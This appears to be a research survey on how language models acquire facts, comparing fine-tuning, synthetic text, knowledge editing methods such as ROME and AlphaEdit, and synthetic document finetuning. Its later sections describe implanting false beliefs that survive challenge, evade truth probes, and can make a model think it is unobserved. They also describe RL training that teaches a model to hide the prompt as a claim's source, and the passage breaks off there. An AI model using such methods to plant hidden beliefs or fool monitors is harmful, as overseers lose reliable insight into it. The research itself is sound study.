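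A follow-up test suggests that the habit of guessing is real too. The researchers kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of factual claims that the model had already learned. When it had learned all of them, it declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it had learned half, it declined 13, and when it had learned none, 4. The answers in the three sets also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. This result is compatible with the interference account, because Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had learned well, whereas many of the 500 people were obscure, and for them the main question is whether the model declines to write when it lacks the facts.

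Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data damages a model's knowledge of old facts less than fine-tuning on lists of new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, its accuracy on known facts fell by less than 3 points, ending about 7 points below the highest level that any of their training methods reached. With self-distillation, its accuracy rose by 3 points, and another model rated its answers slightly higher than those of the model fine-tuned without self-distillation.

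Fine-tuning on more examples can also lower accuracy. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, reported that models trained on 1,920 questions did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. The 14% figure seems to compare 240 partly known facts with 1,920 unknown ones, so it mixes the effects of size and familiarity. When both sets contained unknown facts, Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower with the larger set. The researchers could also reverse up to 90% of fine-tuning's changes to the weights without lowering accuracy, and in some cases this raised it by more than 10 points. That fits the idea that much of the training disturbed old facts instead of storing new ones. The models were trained for only one pass through the data, so stopping early may not always prevent the damage.

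### Repetition and variety

In these experiments, "learning" a new fact meant reproducing the answer to a training question. That is a weak test of learning, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already shown in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography contained six facts. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996, studied Communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They pretrained a small model from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and asked it the same questions about the other half.

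With one biography per person, the model could predict over 99% of the facts from the biography text before them, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were about birthdays, which always came right after the name. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better on the other facts. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

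The researchers found out why by probing the models' internal values. After training on single biographies, they could read a person's employer from those values only right before the employer's name appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied Communications at MIT works for Meta. That is true of Anya, but it doesn't help when a question gives only her name. After training on varied biographies, the researchers could read all six facts as soon as the model had processed the name. By the definitions used earlier, the first model had encoded the facts but could not recall them, and repeating the same text more times did not help.

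The training text also has to repeat each fact many times. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on facts about up to 20 million invented people and calculated how much information the models stored. They stored about two bits per weight when the text stated each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when it did so 100 times. At two bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to be why a few thousand new facts are hard to learn. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models trained on 100 repetitions of each fact stored about a twentieth as much as they did without the useless text.

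Slow learning has another cause, at least in small models trained from scratch. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also used invented biographies and found that learning had three phases. The model first learned which answers were common, such as the cities people often come from. Its score then stopped improving while it developed the attention patterns that link a name to the facts about that person, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. The model began to learn individual facts only after the plateau. A pretrained model already has such patterns, so it doesn't need to develop them again, but Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones.

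### Turning a few documents into many

If a model needs many varied statements of each fact, a developer with only a few documents can have a language model write more. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about the connections between two or three of them at a time. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals.

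After training on this new text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original texts without access to those texts, up from 39.5% before. Training on the originals alone lowered its score, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than training on the new text. Without any of this training, the model scored 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages into its context, so training on the new text provided about 80% of the improvement that search did.

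GPT-4 wrote the new text with the originals in front of it, and the researchers argue that it rearranged their facts and did not add to them. If a book says that Anna works for Ben and that Ben owns the mill, a model that reads only the book may never connect Anna with the mill. A new text about the two of them states the connection. In a simplified version of their formula, the share of connections that the model knows after t new texts is

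p + C × (1 − (1 − a)^t),

where p is the share that the originals state outright, C is the share that a reader could work out from them, and a is the chance that a new text states any particular one. If p is 10%, C is 50% and a is one in a thousand, the model knows 42% of the connections after 1,000 texts and 53% after 2,000. It can never get past 60%, because no amount of rewriting adds what the originals don't imply.

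In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B generate study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline, quizzing itself or linking a new fact to something familiar, and then write text using each one. They tested the model on 3,449 hard questions from SimpleQA whose answers appear in Wikipedia. For training, they used the relevant pages, with about four billion words of generated text for each method of rewriting.

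| Training on the relevant Wikipedia pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the original pages | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

The original model also got 66% when it had the right page in its context, although a larger model got 91% that way. Training on text written by a model with 70 billion weights worked no better than training on text the small model wrote itself. This makes sense if the facts come from the page and the model writing the text only has to supply variety. Training was a weaker substitute for reading when the questions required reasoning. On questions about company accounts, the trained model got 27% right overall, while the original model got 44% with the documents in its context.

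Accuracy on the original questions fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many Wikipedia pages. The mistakes were often near misses, such as naming Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in a different year. Larger training steps and a lot of ordinary pretraining text solved most of the problem. The researchers then generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles, about 170,000 tokens per article, and trained the model on four passes through this text and an equal amount of ordinary text. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many weights. On the easier Natural Questions, it gained only about two points.

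### How much text is that?

Changing a model's behaviour takes much less text than teaching it facts. Zhang and Wu found in *Dissecting learning and forgetting in language model finetuning* that fine-tuning quickly shifts the topics and style a model favours, but that the model learns facts slowly and needs much more of its capacity to do so. This helps explain how Zhou and colleagues could turn a pretrained model into a decent assistant with 1,000 examples. The table compares two datasets for teaching behaviour with the text researchers used to teach facts.

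| Training text | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | about 10 million tokens | 52,000 varied requests |
| Tülu 3 | about 500 million tokens | many kinds of task |
| Yang and colleagues | 455 million tokens | 265 articles and short books |
| Lin and colleagues, first experiment | about 4 billion words | the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 questions |
| Lin and colleagues, second experiment | 1 trillion tokens | 6 million Wikipedia articles |

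Preference data carries less still: at one bit each, all the machine-made comparisons in Bai and colleagues' study come to about 23 kilobytes.

Suppose that a sentence stating a fact takes 20 tokens and that a model must be trained on the fact 1,000 times to learn it. Each fact then takes 20,000 tokens, and a dataset the size of Alpaca could teach 500 facts if it contained nothing else. A large pretrained model probably needs fewer repetitions than the small models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so the true number of facts could be several times higher. But Alpaca wasn't written to teach facts, and it may state most of its facts only once.

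The range of subjects in the training text matters as well as its total size. Tülu 3 is slightly larger than the text Yang and colleagues used to teach Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and books, but it covers a far wider range of subjects. A developer can concentrate training text on a constitution, as Yang and colleagues did with their small library. Claude's constitution is about 35,000 tokens long, so at 350 tokens of training text for each original token, it would need roughly 12 million tokens, only a little more than Alpaca contains.

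## Can knowledge editing rewrite a single fact?

Training can teach a model a new fact, but it takes many varied statements of that fact and can damage facts the model learned earlier. Knowledge editing aims to replace one fact without changing the rest. Instead of training on text, it calculates a change to a small part of the weights and adds it directly.

### A memory in the middle layers

Most editing methods are based on an idea about how the feed-forward networks in a transformer's blocks store facts. Each network has two weight matrices. The first helps turn a token's vector into a key, and the second turns the key into a value, which the block adds back to the token's vector. (These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.) On this view, the key identifies the subject of the text, and the value contains some of that subject's attributes. After the words "Space Needle",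 for example, the value might encode that the tower is in Seattle.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which hid the subject from the model. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one vector from the first run, and measured how much more likely "Seattle" became.

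Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring the output of a feed-forward network at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that the middle feed-forward networks retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read its whole name.

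### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether they could also write to this memory. For example, an editor might want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. The editor picks a middle layer, using the results of causal tracing. W is the second matrix of its feed-forward network.
2. The model reads "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. The average of the keys at the last token is k.
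3. The editor searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the network's normal output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
4. The editor replaces W with

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here Wk is the value the key currently retrieves, so v − Wk is the change the edit must make. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it measures how strongly those keys point in each direction. The new matrix gives W_new k = v exactly, and of all the matrices that do, it changes the values for the Wikipedia keys least, measured by the sum of squared differences.

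For example, let W leave every key as it is, so that k = (1, 1) retrieves (1, 1), and let the new value be v = (1, 6). Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so other keys use the first number more than the second. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25 and v − Wk = (0, 5). The formula adds the key's first number, plus four times its second, to the second number of the value. The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 6), but it also turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (0, 5). The edit does less damage in the direction that other facts use most, but it affects any fact whose key overlaps with the Space Needle's.

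If C had only ones on its diagonal, the formula would have the same form as the one Dherin and colleagues used to describe the effect of a prompt.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" doesn't change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", which needs a separate edit. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the original fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing works.

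### Editing many facts at once

MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handled about 100 times as many edits as other approaches. It spreads the change over several layers. In each one, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update as

Δ = (V − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts to edit and the columns of V are their new values. ROME insists on the new value, but MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. With the numbers from the example, this formula would raise the second number of the value for (1, 1) by only 2.8 instead of 5. In return, it would change the values for (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 0.6 and 2.2 instead of 1 and 4.

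Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off. They estimated which directions the model's existing facts use from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and confined every edit to the remaining directions, called the null space. If P is the matrix that removes the used directions and K₀ contains the keys to protect, then PK₀ = 0, so

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The protected facts keep exactly the same values. Suppose every protected key in the example had zero as its second number. The editor could then add five times the key's second number to the value, turning (1, 1) into (1, 6) without affecting (1, 0). AlphaEdit also penalises large changes and changes to facts from earlier edits.

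The guarantee is only approximate because real keys use every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues treated a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, was below 0.01.

### How researchers score an edit

Researchers usually test whether an edit worked, whether it carries over to rephrased questions, and whether it leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, for this purpose. After single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one 100% of the time on the edited sentence and 96.4% of the time on rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this rate to 40.4%.

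These scores compare only two answers. If "Paris" has a 3% probability and "Seattle" 2%, the edit counts as a success even though the model will probably write something else. Many later studies check the words of the answer instead, but give the model a lot of help.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, identified four ways the usual test helps an edited model. The test often repeats the exact prompt from the edit, with no other instructions. It uses teacher forcing, meaning it supplies the correct earlier words of the answer even if the model got them wrong. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce "Röntgen". The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added "ends at noon on April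 2nd", which the usual test would have cut off. Finally, the test gives partial credit for matching tokens.

The researchers edited models to correct their wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, then let the models write freely and had another model mark the results. For Llama 2, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%, whereas earlier studies reported about 96%. Scores on the older benchmarks also fell sharply under this marking, so the gap was not mainly due to harder questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first two columns cover single edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and the last covers 1,000 edits in a row to the same copy.

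| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| WISE (added memory) | 91% | 12% | 7% |
| GRACE (added memory) | 100% | 2% | 2% |

A single ROME edit usually changes the answer a user would see, though it fails nearly a third of the time. A long series of these edits leaves the model almost useless.

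*CRANE* (2026) found further problems with editing newer models that reason about both text and images. Methods that changed the weights enough to generalise also destroyed the format of the model's reasoning, while methods that made no deep changes did not generalise. Reasoning models were also more likely to produce reasoning that contradicted an edit when it conflicted with their other knowledge.

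### "Is not English"

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that an edit might only link a name to a word. One edit changed a model's answer for the first language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French, which is correct, to English. The researchers then gave the model the unfinished sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still continued with "English".

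They tested nine methods, making 2,000 edits with each. On a version of CounterFact, Llama 3 8B with MEMIT edits gave the new answer 98.2% of the time for the ordinary sentence and 69.4% for the negated one. AlphaEdit's figures were 95.6% and 73.1%. The researchers overstate their results when they say every method collapsed on all four datasets. On one dataset, the figures for MEMIT were 77.5% and 6.2%, so the word "not" clearly made a difference. Even on that dataset, editing the model with the negated sentence made it give the unwanted answer to the ordinary one 43.6% of the time.

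Their other test is harder to explain away. They asked Qwen 2.5 whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits, the model completed 93.4% of the edited sentences correctly but labelled only 37.3% of the statements true, less than the 50% expected from guessing. General damage from 2,000 edits could account for some of the errors, but the model had hardly adopted the statements as beliefs if it labelled most of them false.

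### Ripple effects

A changed fact should often change others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and built a test with 5,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The researchers then check six things:

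- Logic: Prince is now Nicholas's sibling too.
- Facts about the new answer: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- Indirect descriptions: Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Other names: Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother.
- Other correct answers: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
- Other attributes: Prince's mother is still the same person.

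The three editing methods tested changed the edited fact itself effectively but often failed to make the related changes that should follow from it, known as ripple effects. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that two-step questions gave models the most trouble in this test, and that in other work scores fell as the number of steps increased.

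The design of ROME may explain some of these failures. ROME stores the new fact under a key for the subject's name, but "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain the word "Prince". The model first has to identify the founder, and it may do so only after the layer that contains the edit, too late to retrieve the new fact.

Cohen and colleagues tested only consequences within two steps of the edit, so their test could miss more distant contradictions. Some later methods add the consequences explicitly. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find facts that follow from an edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces the new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The stories improved results on every dataset in the study. Over five batches of edits, the model forgot a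 little of what it had learned from earlier batches, but its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, didn't fall.

### Damage from repeated edits

Small side effects accumulate when a model is edited repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive ROME and MEMIT edits first made models gradually forget other facts, then caused a sudden collapse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced this to repeated edits disrupting the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. A model's general abilities depend heavily on these directions.

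AlphaEdit was meant to prevent such damage but did not eliminate it. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the original in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the share of similar subjects for which the correct answer was more probable than the new one fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit's null space is approximate, so part of each edit affects the facts it is supposed to protect. This leakage grew with successive edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

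Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers. At 5,000, the new answer was ahead in only 49% of cases for Llama 3 8B, about the same as random choice. By 10,000, the model's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1. GPT-J fell from 99.8% to 48.3% at 5,000 edits but was back at 97.8% by 10,000, and the researchers don't know whether it recovered or the test was faulty. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, perhaps because their layers have a different design. Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, which may be due to the published code or to the edits themselves.

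The strongest technical reply came in November 2026 from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. They found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 successive edits, but that making 10,000 edits together still worked. Leaving out two weighting constants, the change for a whole batch is

Δ = BA⁻¹, with A = C + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σ (vᵢ − Wkᵢ)kᵢᵀ,

where W is the original matrix and the sums run over all the edits so far. A new edit adds one term to each sum, so an editor can reach the batch result one fact at a time. Under the researchers' assumptions, the worst-case growth of the weights is then bounded however many edits there are. With methods that ignore earlier edits, the bound rises in proportion to their number. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes another solution, a normalisation step that keeps long series of edits stable and even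 lets early edits help later ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, which protects the strongest directions, improved results in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

These results suggest that collapse is probably avoidable. But a method that matches the batch result is only as useful as batch editing itself. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, yet no method in that comparison reached 30% on the realistic test.

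### Which other facts should change?

Even with a perfect editing method, someone would have to decide what the model should believe afterwards. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that philosophers have studied this problem for decades, under the name of belief revision, without agreeing on a solution. Suppose an edit tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. The edit doesn't determine whether they are both American, both Canadian or both something else. Similarly, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where he lives instead.

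The right response also depends on what else the model believes and where the claim comes from. An edit that puts the Space Needle in London comes with no source or explanation, so the tower might have moved, there might be a second one, or the claim might be false. If a model can write as many different characters, it is also unclear whose belief the edit should change.

Hase and colleagues then built an artificial world in which these questions had answers. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about people and things whose attributes depended on each other in known ways. Someone's education, for instance, affected their likely occupation:

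P(job | person) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school | person),

where the sum runs over the schools. Suppose 60% of people who went to one university are politicians, compared with 10% of people from the other schools. If an edit makes it 95% likely that a woman went to that university, the chance that she is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

The researchers edited the model with a restricted form of fine-tuning that performs about as well as ROME. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time but answered the related question correctly only 1% of the time. The model also hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so a larger model might do better. But unclear consequences can't explain the poor result, because the researchers had defined exactly what should follow from each edit.

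The philosophical objection applies to every way of changing beliefs, including retraining a model or telling a person some news, so it isn't a reason to reject editing in particular. It is also most serious for invented facts, which most editing tests use because the model can't already know them. When a fact really has changed, an editor can look up what else is true. Someone who adds the winner of the 2026 midterms, for example, can look up the new committee chairs rather than work them out. Hase and colleagues themselves consider editing necessary, since developers need some way to correct individual beliefs, and they suggest testing it on real events after a model's cutoff.

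If we accept this reply, the editor must also find the new fact's consequences and put them into the model. A few more edits may be enough for a handful of related facts, but when there are many, the editor has to write stories and practice questions about the new fact and go back to training the model on text.

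## How deeply does a model believe a fact it has been given?

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on a new claim together with its consequences. A developer has one language model write thousands of documents that all treat the claim as true, then trains another model on them as if they were more pretraining text. Anthropic makes its training documents about Claude's constitution in a similar way.

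Researchers usually test SDF on false claims, because a model that already knew a fact would get it right whether or not the training worked. A developer may also want to use a false claim to see how a model behaves when it thinks nobody reviews its code, which is hard to arrange in reality. The method works for true claims too. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found that synthetic documents taught models about real events after their cutoff roughly as well as the same amount of real news text. A developer could presumably teach Claude Opus 5 the midterm result this way.

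### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

1. The developer writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes evidence for the claim and some of its consequences.
2. A language model picks out the key facts and lists kinds of document that might mention each one, such as textbooks or news articles. It turns each kind into several specific ideas and writes documents for each idea.
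3. The language model checks every document against the description and rewrites it.
4. The developer puts a short tag at the start of each document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. The other model trains on this mixture by predicting each token, as in pretraining, except that it doesn't have to predict the tag.

Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model is more likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

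The description in the first step settles some of the questions that Hase and colleagues raised about editing. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same. An edit to a single sentence doesn't determine which would happen, but the description can.

Wang and colleagues originally reported that the rewriting step made a large difference. In June 2025 they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not been given the description, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

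*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the method. It used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, or about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5. The model typically began to adopt a claim after one to five million tokens.

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. Documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Diverse documents were hardly better than paraphrases of the description on direct questions about the claim, but they were much better at getting the model to use the claim elsewhere.

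### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They measure it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it?
- Robustness: does the model stick to the fact when it examines its own beliefs or when someone argues against it?
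- Internal representation: do the model's internal values for the fact look like those for true statements?

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and knowledge editing on 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, each as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, the method designed to leave existing facts unchanged. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

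The claims varied in how strongly they conflicted with what the model knew.

| Type of claim | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | News that contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
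| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

The results for events after the cutoff overstate how well every method works. The researchers chose surprising real events and wrote false versions in which those events didn't happen, so even the untrained model often preferred the false version.

### Smart ovens and bakery budgets

To test whether the cake claim carried over to other tasks, the researchers asked a model trained on it to write software for a smart oven, using a prompt that didn't mention 450°F. They also asked it about heat safety in commercial bakeries. Slocum and colleagues' summary of the study describes a third test, in which the model had to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the estimate should depend on the baking temperature.

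Both prompted models and SDF models generally used the false claims in such tasks, though less often when the claims were egregious. The SDF documents were all in English, but the SDF models' answers matched the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The edited models mostly failed to use the claims. This comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one object with another in a short sentence, whereas the researchers wanted to implant a whole story. They had to split each description into single sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Identifying it makes the edit less precise, because AlphaEdit then attaches the new fact to a vector that also represents the extra words. Making more edits with different wordings didn't help.

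The size of the change to the weights doesn't explain why SDF did better. When Slocum and colleagues restricted SDF to rank-1 changes, the same form as a ROME edit, it still implanted the claims firmly given ten passes through the documents. But training spread these changes over many matrices, and each change had to fit thousands of varied texts.

Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to use what they learned. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that the models they trained with SDF at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but didn't take it into account in later tests. The models were more likely to use the fact if the documents were about the same sort of task as the test. For example, a model working on a company's TypeScript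 code is more likely to apply a claim about European regulators if the documents discuss regulation of TypeScript services. Højmark and Scheurer mainly used models that were smaller than Llama 3.3 70B or had a different design, and they suggest that larger models may have less need for documents that match the task.

### Under challenge

In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that the amendment had narrowly passed. They then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted and edited models both said that voters had defeated the amendment. The SDF model said that it had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information".

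In another test, a second model argued against the claim over several turns. The SDF model defended the Kansas result by citing details from its documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model apologised and eventually called its own account "problematic", although it never gave the real result. The second model's arguments weren't very good in this example. It mostly insisted that a four-point margin was too small to change the law at once, but a narrow referendum win still counts.

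Across most of the claims, prompted models often gave up a claim under pressure, while SDF models usually kept it unless it was egregious. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in how well claims took hold, on most measures.

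More reasoning didn't help the models reject the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes, then settled on 450°F anyway. It changed its mind partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. Larger models were no better at rejecting the claims than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that current reasoning training does little to encourage models to question what they firmly believe.

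Contradicting documents did weaken the implanted claims. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models often switched to it. But when the search returned a detailed account of the false claim, the original model often switched to that, even though it had learned the truth in training. Jeripity Venkata's experiments with false statements also showed that text in the context easily overrides ordinary knowledge, so this result doesn't show that SDF beliefs are unusually shallow.

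### What truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues used 200 general-knowledge questions to train a probe that separates true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually labelled the false claim true and the correct fact false, except when the claim was egregious.

The probe labelled the prompted claims true even though the models often abandoned them when challenged. It may therefore detect what the model is treating as true in the current context, which isn't enough to establish belief.

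For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the topic left out. Because the training data included implanted falsehoods, this adversarial probe could learn whatever distinguished them from real facts.

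It identified most of the false claims but missed all the SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The researchers found no single direction in the model's internal values that reliably separated these claims from genuine knowledge.

A probe may be able to detect an implanted claim even if the model believes it, though. The probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, and SDF models often named the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The probe may have picked up this trace of the documents' style. Including implanted true claims was meant to prevent that, but documents about a true claim would be less likely to call it surprising.

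### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train one model to believe any claim in its prompt. The method puts a claim in a marked field of the system prompt and follows it with a document that assumes the claim is true. For example, a statement that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has vanished is followed by a wistful article about its disappearance. The model learns to predict the document but not the claim. The training data also includes ordinary conversations, which are meant to keep the model behaving normally when the field is empty or holds something irrelevant.

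They then tested Qwen3-8B on claims it had never seen. They filled the field with the statement that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 and asked the model how old Apple was. It wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", assumed the year was 2023, and answered 28.

On simple questions, belief in unseen claims rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond 100 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. These figures may include answers that cited the prompt. Excluding such answers, the rate was about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6, again excluding answers that cited the prompt.

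When asked about a claim's consequences or for an estimate that depended on it, the trained model did nearly as well as models given SDF on that one claim, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse under pressure. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model still held the claim at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but models with ordinary SDF did better.

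The result was less impressive for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or more claims, it acted on about 90% of unseen ones, but mostly by openly following the prompt. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

### When the test becomes the target

Sutradhar and Roger used RL to try to stop the model from citing the prompt. They rewarded responses that treated the claim as true and never named the prompt as its source, in either the thinking or the final answer. This training raised the share of conversations in which the 8-billion-parameter model maintained its claim from 47% to 55%, and matched ordinary SDF on some other tests.

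The trouble is that the reward is almost the same as the measure of belief. In symbols,

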